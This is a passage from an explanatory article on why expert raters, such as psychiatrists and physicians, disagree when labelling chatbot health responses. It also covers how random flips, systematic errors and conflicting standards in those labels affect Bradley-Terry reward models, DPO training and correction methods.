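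| Construct ambiguity | The definition forbids "encouraging" users to stop treatment but doesn't say whether failing to object counts | The labels converge once someone rewrites the criterion |
| Conflicting standards | Both know it was lithium and read the definition alike, but one thinks a firm warning would drive the user away and the other thinks the chatbot owes the user one anyway | The difference is stable and survives discussion |

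The table extends a division by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who trace disagreement to the raters, the material and the instructions. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) use a similar scheme for medical experts in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*. Slips and conflicting standards both come from the raters, but a second reading can reduce only the slips.

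Construct ambiguity and conflicting standards are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a longer definition could always have specified whose standard to apply.

### Labelling the same response twice

A developer can estimate how often raters make mistakes by having them rate some responses again weeks later, without telling them that the responses are repeats. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses on five-point scales, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But different annotators' judgements of meaning correlated at 0.45, so mistakes probably explain little of that disagreement.

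Annotators are less consistent on some other tasks. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators' scores correlated at 0.79 with their own scores from five months earlier and at about 0.67 with other people's. Some disagreement would therefore have remained even if all the annotators had applied the same standard.

Experts can be inconsistent too, especially about borderline cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, barely more than the 48% agreement another study found across pathologists.

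Repeat labelling does not catch a rater who misunderstands the definition and makes the same mistake twice, and it makes a rater who remembers their first response look more consistent than they are. *VariErr NLI* (2024) addresses the first problem by asking for reasons. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and wrote an explanation for each label. They then reviewed their own explanations and one another's. Many items that started with several labels lost some of them when annotators rejected their own reasoning, and more when their peers rejected it. An annotator's rejection of their own label is good evidence of an error, but a peer's rejection is weaker evidence because the peer may simply hold another view.

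### Adding what the raters didn't know

The best evidence on missing information comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's general health benchmark. Physicians judged whether chatbot responses met written criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judgements, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

For some prompts, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the situation was uncertain and why. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt left out context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, almost the same rate as where nothing was uncertain. One explanation is that physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when they don't know the right treatment.

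Nobody supplied the missing context and asked the physicians again, so the comparison isn't a direct test. Prompts that lack context may also have criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the chatbot asked the right questions. The comparison doesn't appear to adjust for that.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) did add context, but their rater was a language model. It scored the safety of chatbots' health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a user with a detailed profile. The same advice scored about 5 for a generic user and 3 for a highly vulnerable one. If people react similarly, two raters who imagine different users could differ by two points without either being careless.

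Users may not supply the missing details themselves. Kempermann and colleagues rewrote the prompts to include up to five facts that people said they would likely disclose, or that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Scores with and without the full profile still differed.

Raters can also report when they lack information. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured each person's uncertainty about an item separately from disagreement between people. People rated the toxicity of online comments and the similarity of word pairs, and the researchers added context to the items that left individuals unsure. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, individual uncertainty fell by 26% for toxicity and 21% for word pairs.

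Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement between raters, by 3.5% for toxicity and 2.1% for word pairs. A rater who learns more about a case may become more confident in an opinion that others don't share. When confident raters disagree, the definition is probably unclear or they hold different standards, so more background on the user won't help much.

### Rewriting the criterion and talking it over

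Chen and Zhang had a group discuss the items that divided people most and write new guidelines. Disagreement fell by 22% for word similarity but only 11% for toxicity. Perhaps people disagree about word similarity mostly because "similar" is vague, and about toxicity partly because they object to different things, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A large gap between raters isn't enough to identify its cause. In one round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two annotators from earlier rounds marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Slips are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The new annotator may have misunderstood a definition that the others had learned to apply, or may have understood it and had a lower threshold for stigma. A conversation could settle this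 quickly. If the new annotator said, "I didn't know we were leaving out jokes", that would suggest the definition was unclear. An answer like "I know, but jokes like that are stigmatising" would suggest that the annotators had different standards.

When three sleep technologists met to resolve disagreements about which stage of sleep a recording showed, Schaekermann and colleagues found that they mostly argued about the guidelines and whether a particular pattern was present. Sometimes they agreed as soon as someone changed the display settings, so they had been disagreeing because they saw the data differently. But discussion also caused a problem, because the technologists tended to favour whichever colleague was most dominant or seemed most expert. The researchers therefore hid participants' identities in the online version of the discussion, which 36 experts used to review 4,543 disputed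 cases.

Raters can come to agree after a discussion because it cleared up a misunderstanding or because someone gave in. They don't always just give in, since Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) found in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* that deliberation can make crowd workers' answers more accurate. To check whether someone gave in, a developer could have the raters label new responses alone a few weeks later. If they disagree in the same way as before, they probably never changed their minds.

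### The boundaries item

The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses for Jafari and colleagues agreed least about boundaries, the scale on which Rater C gave 92% of responses a 2. In interviews after the ratings, Rater C reported giving a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

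Careless mistakes can't explain a pattern this regular. Rater C argued that a chatbot should always state its limits because it can't know how isolated its users are or whom they could consult. Although this argument relies on missing information, more information about a particular user might not change Rater C's score.

The rubric explains much of this disagreement. The item measures how clearly the response communicates the model's role and limits "as well as" when the user needs professional help, so a single score covers both psychiatrists' requirements. A response with a referral but no reminder partly fits the descriptions of both a 2 and a 4, which is how Rater A could give a 4 where Rater C gave a 2.

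Rater A's error alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because both psychiatrists seem to have applied only the half of the description that they cared about. A 4 calls for a "clear role statement", which Rater A seems to have overlooked. But a 2 calls for a response that "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and it's unlikely that 92% of responses did.

This looks like a conflict of values that affected the labels because the criterion was unclear. The criterion did not say whether a reminder was necessary, so each psychiatrist applied a standard they already held. Rater B may instead have scored an overall impression of the response, since B's scores for boundaries and empathy correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C.

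Raters would probably agree on the label if the guidelines said, "Give no more than a 2 unless the response states that it comes from an AI." Rater A could apply this rule perfectly and still think it was a bad one. The developer would have decided how chatbots should treat their users, and high agreement among raters would not be evidence that the decision was right.

A more flexible solution is to ask separately whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists could then agree on what the response contains, and the developer could decide how much each part should count. If the developer later changed its mind, it could recalculate the scores without having the responses rated again.

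### Whether there is a true score to average towards

Jafari and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that averaging expert ratings doesn't bring a developer closer to the truth. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The psychiatrists were well qualified, calibrated together and used the same rubric.
2. Their scores differed widely and in consistent directions.
3. The differences came from coherent clinical philosophies rather than from errors or misunderstandings.
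4. Each philosophy is defensible, and no test can show that one of them is correct.
5. The scores therefore don't scatter around a true value, and their average is a compromise that matches nobody's judgement.

The ratings clearly show that the psychiatrists differed widely and consistently, but they are much weaker evidence that clinical philosophies caused the differences. Only one psychiatrist in the study held each philosophy, so the study can't show whether another culturally oriented psychiatrist would score like Rater C. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so some of the disagreement about individual responses could be inconsistency in a psychiatrist's own scoring.

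The timing of the interviews is also a problem, because people can usually give a coherent account of scores they have already assigned, whether or not they had those reasons in mind at the time. Researchers can also find a philosophy to fit almost any pattern of scores. Jafari and colleagues fitted one to Rater C's harm scores, even though Rater C had probably read the harm scales backwards.

A stronger study would recruit several psychiatrists of each orientation, record their views before they rated anything, and predict their scores. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical framework in advance, and they describe their own result as an existence proof that needs replication.

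The fourth premise treats a question that nobody can answer yet as one that has no answer. Rater B worried that a cold response would make someone close the chat and not try again. Rater A worried that reassurance could delay treatment for years. Both are predictions that a study could test by following users for long enough. Some of the apparent clash of values might be a factual disagreement about which responses lead people to get help. People could still disagree about how to weigh the outcomes, for example whether to accept more reliance on chatbots in order to reach people who have no other support.

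The conclusion about averages holds for the boundaries scale. The average of a 2 and a 4 is a 3, which the rubric describes as a response that has a partial disclaimer but is "still mildly over-directive". If the response contained no disclaimer and gave no orders, that description is wrong on both counts. But an average could still be useful on scales where the psychiatrists' standards were more alike, such as active listening.

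Jafari and colleagues also doubt that adjudication, in which raters discuss disputed cases and settle on a label, would have helped. The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes calibrating, and more discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. To reach agreement, one psychiatrist would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. And as Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," whereas adjudication depends on there being a correct answer to find.

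The sleep technologists deferred to dominant colleagues, so conformity is a real risk. The other two reasons assume that the disagreement was philosophical and had no correct answer, but adjudication could have helped to show whether that was true. If the psychiatrists had discussed a few disputed scores for boundaries, they would probably have discovered within minutes that Rater C required a reminder and Rater A didn't. They could then have said whether they objected to a rule or hadn't known there was one. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that better calibration might address some of the differences.

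### Whether better rubrics would remove most disagreement

The opposing view is that experts disagree mainly because developers ask them vague questions. The boundaries item supports this, as does the much higher agreement among clinicians who used the VERA-MH form or the five yes-or-no codes for suicide responses. HealthBench, which had 186 physicians answer yes-or-no questions, also supports it. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. No physician in this larger group, which answered narrower questions, had an effect like Rater C's.

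Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise agreement much. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in whether the physicians disagreed. Criteria with more evaluative language produced slightly more disagreement.

These percentages understate the influence of the criterion. Whether two physicians disagree about a case is a yes-or-no outcome, and most of the variance in such outcomes is chance that no rubric could remove. The published figures imply that disagreement rates for different criteria have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around an average of 23%. Replacing a criterion one standard deviation above the average with one that far below it would reduce disagreement from about 31% to 14%. Similarly, missing context explained only about 3% of the variance even though it roughly doubled the disagreement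 rate.

HealthBench also can't show what a very explicit rubric would achieve. It has only 34 criteria, and a panel of language models, which agreed with one another only moderately, classified about 70% of them as mainly evaluative. The analysis therefore mostly compares evaluative criteria with each other.

Better rubrics could probably remove much of the disagreement about labels, but perhaps not most of it. Clinicians using the VERA-MH form still gave different ratings in about one in six comparisons. When raters disagree about standards, a rubric removes the disagreement by requiring them all to use one standard.

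### Agreeing on the wrong thing

A developer can also raise agreement by asking an easier question than the one that matters. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* uses fever as an example. Doctors can reliably establish who has a fever, but fever isn't a valid diagnosis, because people with fevers have many different diseases, with different causes and likely courses.

Reliability still limits validity because, under the usual assumptions of test theory, a rating can't correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. For a single psychiatrist's boundaries score, with a reliability of 0.087, the limit is about 0.29. This limit applies when any of the psychiatrists might have supplied the score, but Rater C's scores alone could be a very good measure of whether a response mentions being an AI.

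Clinicians may agree that someone is at high risk of suicide and all be wrong, because they learn about many of the same warning signs. According to Jafari and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Large and colleagues found that clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. Rater A put psychiatrists' accuracy at 54%.

A checklist could make raters agree perfectly without improving the predictions. Suppose 50 people in a group of 10,000 will die by suicide, and a checklist of plainly observable items flags 30 of them and 1,990 others. Any two careful raters would flag the same 2,020 people, for a kappa of 1. But only about 1.5% of the people flagged would die by suicide, and the checklist would miss 20 of the 50 deaths.

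Labels about suicide can still be valid if they aren't meant to predict it. "The user states a wish to die" describes a message, and raters can check it against the text. "The chatbot should have asked about suicidal thoughts" is a judgement about good practice, which clinicians can defend without knowing what the user did next. "The user is at high risk" is a prediction, and agreement between clinicians is poor evidence for it. If a developer replaced the high-risk label with the one about stating a wish to die, raters would almost certainly agree more often, but the new label would miss users who are in danger and don't say so.

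The same can happen when raters score responses. A rule that a safe response must include a crisis line is easy to apply, but a chatbot that pasted the number under every message would always pass, whether or not anyone called. Psychiatrists test the validity of a diagnosis by checking whether patients who share it have a similar course of illness and respond to the same treatments. Researchers could test a safety label in a similar way, by checking whether users who received highly rated responses were more likely to get help.

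### Disagreement as information

Developers often combine several raters' labels into one by majority vote or averaging. CrowdTruth, a framework that Aroyo and Welty introduced in 2013, instead treats the spread of labels as data. In Jafari and colleagues' summary of the framework, disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, and combining the labels discards that information. For example, a majority vote gives the same label to a response that nine out of ten raters call unsafe and one that only six call unsafe.

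The spread of labels is informative only if it isn't mostly mistakes. *VariErr NLI* found that apparent differences of interpretation often hide errors, so a developer who kept every label would keep those errors too.

In the 2023 DICES dataset, raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and demographic factors systematically predicted their disagreement. Kumar and colleagues found similar differences in ratings of online comments. The odds that someone would call a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high if they identified as LGBTQ+, other things being equal. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others being harassed, possibly because they had become used to it.

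Later research gives reasons not to assume that members of a demographic group share a single point of view. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that labels may vary more because of how individuals react to particular items than because of annotators' characteristics or the items alone. In a case study for *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, disagreement came mainly from stable individual tendencies and from certain pairs of annotators who consistently agreed or disagreed. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that adjusting a toxicity classifier's threshold for each demographic group improved its accuracy by 22%, while adjusting it for each person improved it by 86%.

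A demographic difference is also not enough to identify which of the four sources produced it. Black raters were about twice as likely as White raters to call the chatbot's reply about "the lynching tree" unsafe. Some White raters may have lacked the information to recognise the reference to the murder of Black Americans. Others may have recognised it but thought the reply was harmless because the chatbot had evidently misunderstood. A developer could separate these groups by explaining the reference to everyone and asking again, or by collecting a one-sentence reason with each label from the start.

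## What unreliable labels do to reward models

A reward model usually gives each response one score, so the engineers who train it have to merge the raters' judgements regardless of why the raters disagree. If the disagreements are random slips, the learned scores mostly end up too close together. If they come from conflicting standards, the model may learn a preference that few raters hold, or score a topic too high or too low because of one rater's habits.

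### The Bradley-Terry model

Many reward models learn from comparisons: engineers adjust the model so that the response a rater chose tends to score higher than the one the rater rejected. The usual formula linking scores to choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two responses, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

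The predicted chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training works backward from raters' choices, so if they choose A in 73% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is 1.

### Random flips

Suppose a careful rater would prefer A with probability *p*, but a random share *e* of the recorded labels are the wrong way round. A label for A can arise because the rater preferred A and the label is right, or because the rater preferred B and the label is wrong:

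recorded probability = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

With 15% of labels flipped, a true preference of 90% becomes 78%, and one of 60% becomes 57%. Every preference moves towards 50%, but none crosses it as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so the model still learns which response is better.

The learned differences in reward shrink, especially for the clearest pairs. With 15% of labels flipped, the difference falls from 2.2 to 1.3 in the 90% case, and it can't exceed about 1.7 however obvious the choice. The model will therefore underestimate how much worse a dangerous response is than a mediocre one. If a developer adds this safety reward to a helpfulness reward, a dangerous response that looks very helpful might then get a higher total than a safer one.

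More data largely fixes the problem of order. A flip rate of *e* multiplies the signal by 1 − 2*e* without reducing the sampling error, so for close pairs a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels. That is about twice as many at 15% flips, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is consistent with this. With 33.6% of 300,000 labels wrong, results followed the same trend as with clean labels, although the fit was slightly looser and the theory requires more comparisons.

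### From agreement to an error rate

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on 71–77% of responses. If every response is truly either desirable or undesirable, and two clinicians err independently at the same rate *q*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − *q*)² + *q*²

Agreement of 74% then implies an error rate of about 15% for each annotator, and the full range of agreement rates implies 13–18%. A large dataset could compensate for these errors if labels were only flipped at random.

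But the calculation assumes that both clinicians are usually right and have the same error rate, and either assumption could be wrong. An error rate of 85% also solves the equation, because two raters who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. If the error rates differ, one clinician could be right every time and the other wrong 26% of the time.

The most doubtful assumption is that the clinicians' errors are independent. Suppose both clinicians miss the same problem in 10% of responses, and each also errs alone in another 13%. They still agree 74% of the time, but each is wrong 23% of the time. Adding raters who miss the same problems wouldn't correct the shared errors. In Chi and colleagues' study, lay raters often missed replies that endorsed the user's own interpretation, even by majority vote. Where clinicians hold conflicting standards, some of the 26% disagreement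 isn't error.

OpenAI's clinicians judged one response at a time, so the 15% is also not the rate at which comparisons would be reversed. If a developer paired a desirable response with an undesirable one, both labels would have to be wrong to reverse the order, which would happen in about 2% of such pairs. But two equally good responses would get different labels 26% of the time, and each of those pairs would train the model to prefer one response for no valid reason.

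### Disagreement that doesn't average out

Suppose the raters make no mistakes, but half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Raters choose A in 50% of comparisons, so the best-fitting difference in reward is zero, the same as if everyone had been indifferent and tossed a coin. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters would only make the estimate of 50% more precise.

When there are more than two responses, the mix of raters can produce a ranking that is hard to predict. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning a comparison with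 the others. Random label flips don't change this ranking, because they alter every response's average by the same formula.

Clinicians might compare three replies to a user who has stopped taking medication: one with a firm warning, one with a gentle warning, and one with none. If 55% rank them in that order and the other 45% put the gentle warning first, no warning second and the firm warning last, most clinicians prefer the firm warning to the gentle one. But the reward model ranks the gentle warning first, because it wins 72.5% of its comparisons and the firm warning wins 55%. The gentle warning's rate is higher because everyone prefers it to no warning.

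If the training data had contained no replies without a warning, the firm warning would have ranked first. The choice between two clinical standards would then have depended on which other responses someone happened to include. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a general tendency to favour compromise responses over polarising ones. A developer might well want a compromise, but should choose it deliberately.

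Assigning raters by topic can create a different problem. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, Rater C scored chatbots' boundaries much lower than Rater A did. If C had scored every response about eating disorders and A every response about sleep, a reward model trained on the scores would learn to rate boundaries lower in responses about eating disorders.

Comparisons remove part of this effect, since a rater who is equally strict about both responses still picks the better one, but the difference in standards remains. C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, so the model would learn to reward reminders in conversations about eating disorders but not in those about sleep. More labels from the same two people would make the model more confident in this pattern. Assigning raters to topics at random would prevent this with little extra effort, although the model would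 then learn a mixture of their standards.

### Experiments with artificial errors

Researchers usually study noisy labels by adding errors to a dataset and measuring how much performance drops. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. A larger "gold" model defined the correct labels, so they could control exactly how many were wrong.

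Performance was measured as the share of prompts on which the trained model beat its starting version. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. One would expect this pattern from the 1/(1 − 2*e*)² formula, which rises slowly at first and then steeply.

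Jafari and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that even low levels of random noise can drastically degrade reward models. The experiment showed a milder effect, and it did not involve training a reward model on the noisy labels.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models using 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took about 33%. Under the flip formula, the gap would halve at 25% of labels flipped for close pairs and at a lower percentage for clear ones.

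Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, even though the model reversed its preference on 11% of pairs. A developer who monitored accuracy alone would probably miss these reversals. Wu's starting labels also contained errors. The dataset's creators had agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 25% on the same assumptions as before.

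Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half of a reward model's training labels were flipped, its top-scoring responses were no better than random picks. But its own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a developer relying on them would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

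There is also good evidence that reward models are robust to unreliable labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark after the researchers replaced 25% of its training labels with random ones, and 0.757 after they replaced half. Its score on the safety questions fell only from 0.885 to 0.878. Random replacement is milder than flipping labels, because a random label is sometimes right. The safety questions may also have clearer answers than the borderline responses clinicians disagree about.

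### Errors that follow a pattern

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on response length. The table gives the accuracy of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO. Guessing would score 50%.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Depending on length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

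Flipping 10% of labels according to length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The figures don't fall steadily, so some of the variation is probably chance, but the gap between the rows is large. A model can learn a pattern in the errors as readily as a pattern in the correct labels. Clinicians' habits are also patterns, so their effects might be closer to those in the lower row, which is the more worrying one.

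The harm also depends on which pairs have the wrong labels. When Wu flipped 30% of labels, reversing the pairs with the widest gaps in reward left most of the signal intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Raters are most likely to be wrong about close pairs, but an unsure rater would reverse only about half of them, and Wu reversed them all. Gao and colleagues instead simulated raters who were less reliable on close pairs, and found about as much harm as from uniform random noise.

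### Real disagreement

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied existing disagreements by obtaining the individual annotations behind two datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 comparisons. Three to five people had judged each pair, and they clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

The researchers examined why annotators disagreed. Response length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the pairs that divided them, and errors in the response were a factor in only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers were only moderately consistent in identifying causes (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59).

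Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Bradley-Terry theory predicts a small difference in reward for divided pairs, but a small difference identified these pairs no better than chance. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that aggregated reward models can't distinguish full agreement from an even split.

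The theory assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit every pair separately. Real reward models are trained on a few labels for each pair and generalise from other pairs. If longer responses usually win, a model may confidently predict that the longer one is better even where people are split over its length. A model might likewise favour one answer to a disputed clinical question because of a feature nobody intended to reward. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

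### Correcting for noise

One remedy changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − *e*) × loss for the recorded label − *e* × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2*e*)

On average, this cancels the effect of random flips. With *e* at 15%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.21 and the opposite label −0.21. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so each label, right or wrong, affects the model much more and training becomes less stable. At 50%, the formula is undefined.

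The developer also has to know *e*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that *e* is 5–20% in most real annotation, but Gao and colleagues cite estimates of 19–37% for crowd workers. An estimate based on agreement has all the weaknesses described above.

The correction can also do harm if developers mistake a minority's standard for noise. Suppose 85% of clinicians prefer one response and 15% consistently prefer the other. A developer who assumes that 15% of labels are randomly flipped would correct the majority's share to (0.85 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 100%, which removes the minority's preference from the estimate.

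Newer methods try to estimate which labels are unreliable. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance that a label was flipped depended on the example, ordinary DPO was among the methods most sensitive to flips, and existing corrections helped moderately. A method that learned which examples were likely to be flipped did best. The method in *Learning Where It Matters* held accuracy at 63.3% with 10% length-dependent flips, but did no better than ordinary DPO at 40%. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a weighting method slightly outperformed a standard correction when flips were random (a relative error of 0.381 against 0.385).

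A simpler option is to discard doubtful comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that this helped when errors were concentrated in close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random. They measured how doubtful each pair was with the gold model that also defined the right answers, and real developers have no such model. In clinical data, discarding doubtful pairs could also remove the cases in which raters' standards conflict.

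### Learning the spread of labels

A developer can train on the share of raters who chose each response instead of the majority vote. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the difference in reward between two responses. Some models therefore predict both an average reward and a variance for each response. A divisive response could then have the same average as a dull one but a much larger variance.

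Comparisons alone can't determine both the averages and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. They report better results on four datasets, but the extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges. If those models share a bias, the reward model could inherit it.

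In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model that predicted averages and variances chose the preferred response about as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model (66% on one dataset). It was better at detecting divided pairs, though still not very dependable. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, it would identify the divided one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the Bradley-Terry model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible distribution because human ratings often form clusters instead of scattering around an average, as they would if half of clinicians gave a 2 and half gave a 4.

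A developer can use the variance to make a chatbot more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected responses where the two aims conflicted, and penalising those responses made it much less likely to prefer an answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. In mental health, the same caution might lead a chatbot to avoid every response that some clinicians dislike, including blunt questions about suicide that others consider essential.

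### Modelling individual raters

A distribution also doesn't show who disagreed. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) notes that such models can't represent an annotator's identity from one judgement to the next. If half the clinicians object to each of two responses, the model's output doesn't show whether the same half objected both times.

Keeping rater identities solves this. The simplest approach gives each rater a number for how reliably they follow a shared ranking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that one fixed number can't capture how a rater varies between contexts. Personalised reward models learn different preferences for different people or groups, but they need many labels from each rater, and the developer still has to decide whose reward a chatbot should maximise.

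Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that decision explicit. A model predicts how each rater would label an item, and the developer specifies a jury, such as four crisis workers, four psychiatrists and four people who have been suicidal. The system combines the predicted votes of jurors who fit that description. Jafari and colleagues recommend it for preserving disagreement. However, the model may poorly predict the votes of a psychiatrist who labelled only 50 responses, and one member of a profession can't represent the rest.

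### Rubric-based rewards

A rubric-based reward replaces the overall judgement with separate criteria. A grader, usually a language model, checks each one, and fixed weights turn the answers into a score. In a rubric for boundaries, a response might gain two points for recommending professional help when the user needs it and one for stating that it comes from an AI, but lose three for proposing a diagnosis. The developer settles the trade-off between standards by choosing the weights.

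Someone still has to write the criteria and defend the weights. The criteria also create new disagreements, as HealthBench's did among physicians. If the grader wrongly gives credit for a stock phrase, the mistake is systematic, and training will make the phrase increasingly common.

### Clinicians' disagreement as training data

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that records uncertainty in clinicians' preferences. Of its 203 questions about psychiatric practice, 57 questions on triage and documentation have several defensible answers. Eight clinicians rated each of the five possible answers to these questions from 0 to 100, producing 657 sets of ratings. If each clinician had rated every question once, there would be only 456 sets. Some must therefore have rated the same question more than once, so the data could also show how consistent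 individual clinicians were.

The researchers converted the ratings to comparisons and extended the Bradley-Terry model:

P(clinician *a* prefers answer *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[γ*ₐ* + α*ₐ*(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)]))

The β values are the answers' strengths, which are the same for all clinicians. Each clinician has their own α, which measures how sharply they separate the answers, and their own offset γ. The researchers turned the strengths into a probability for each answer. Developers could use these probabilities as soft labels instead of a single correct answer. The answer that the question's author preferred was among the top three on every question, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked it last at least once.

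This model suits clinicians who differ in how strict or decisive they are, but not those with opposite standards, because the researchers kept every α between 0.5 and 2. A clinician who ranked the answers in reverse would need a negative α, so the model has to treat that clinician's ratings mostly as noise. The final probabilities also leave out the uncertainty in the estimates.

None of the studies discussed here trained a reward model on real disagreement among clinicians. Lamparth and colleagues designed their dataset for evaluation and trained no reward model on it. Gao and colleagues added errors artificially, as did Wu. Zhang and colleagues used real disagreement, but not from clinicians.

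Jafari and colleagues predict that a reward model trained on labels like those from their psychiatrists would learn raters' idiosyncrasies as much as real differences in quality. That is plausible if the model is trained on scores, but less so if it is trained on comparisons. Rater C, the strictest psychiatrist, gave 92% of responses a 2 for boundaries, so C would express no preference between two randomly chosen responses about 85% of the time and would have the least influence on most pairs.

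C would still prefer the rare response that included a reminder. If A and B didn't mind the reminder, the model could learn to reward a warm response that also mentioned its limits and recommended professional help, and all three psychiatrists might approve of it. So an average score that matches nobody's judgement can still reward a response that everyone likes. This fails when the psychiatrists disagree about whether a change is an improvement, for example if B found the reminder cold enough to drive users away.

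Researchers could test this with Jafari and colleagues' ratings. They could adapt an existing reward model four times, once to each psychiatrist's scores and once to the average, and have each version choose from the same new responses. The psychiatrists would then rate the chosen responses without knowing which version chose each one. With only 360 responses to learn from, the models might differ by chance, so the researchers would need to repeat the training several times.

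## What unreliable labels do to safety classifiers and their test scores

Unlike a reward model, a safety classifier has to find a few harmful messages among a very large number of harmless ones. When harm is that rare, an error rate that hardly matters in a balanced set of examples can leave more messages labelled wrongly than correctly labelled as harmful.

### When the harm is rare

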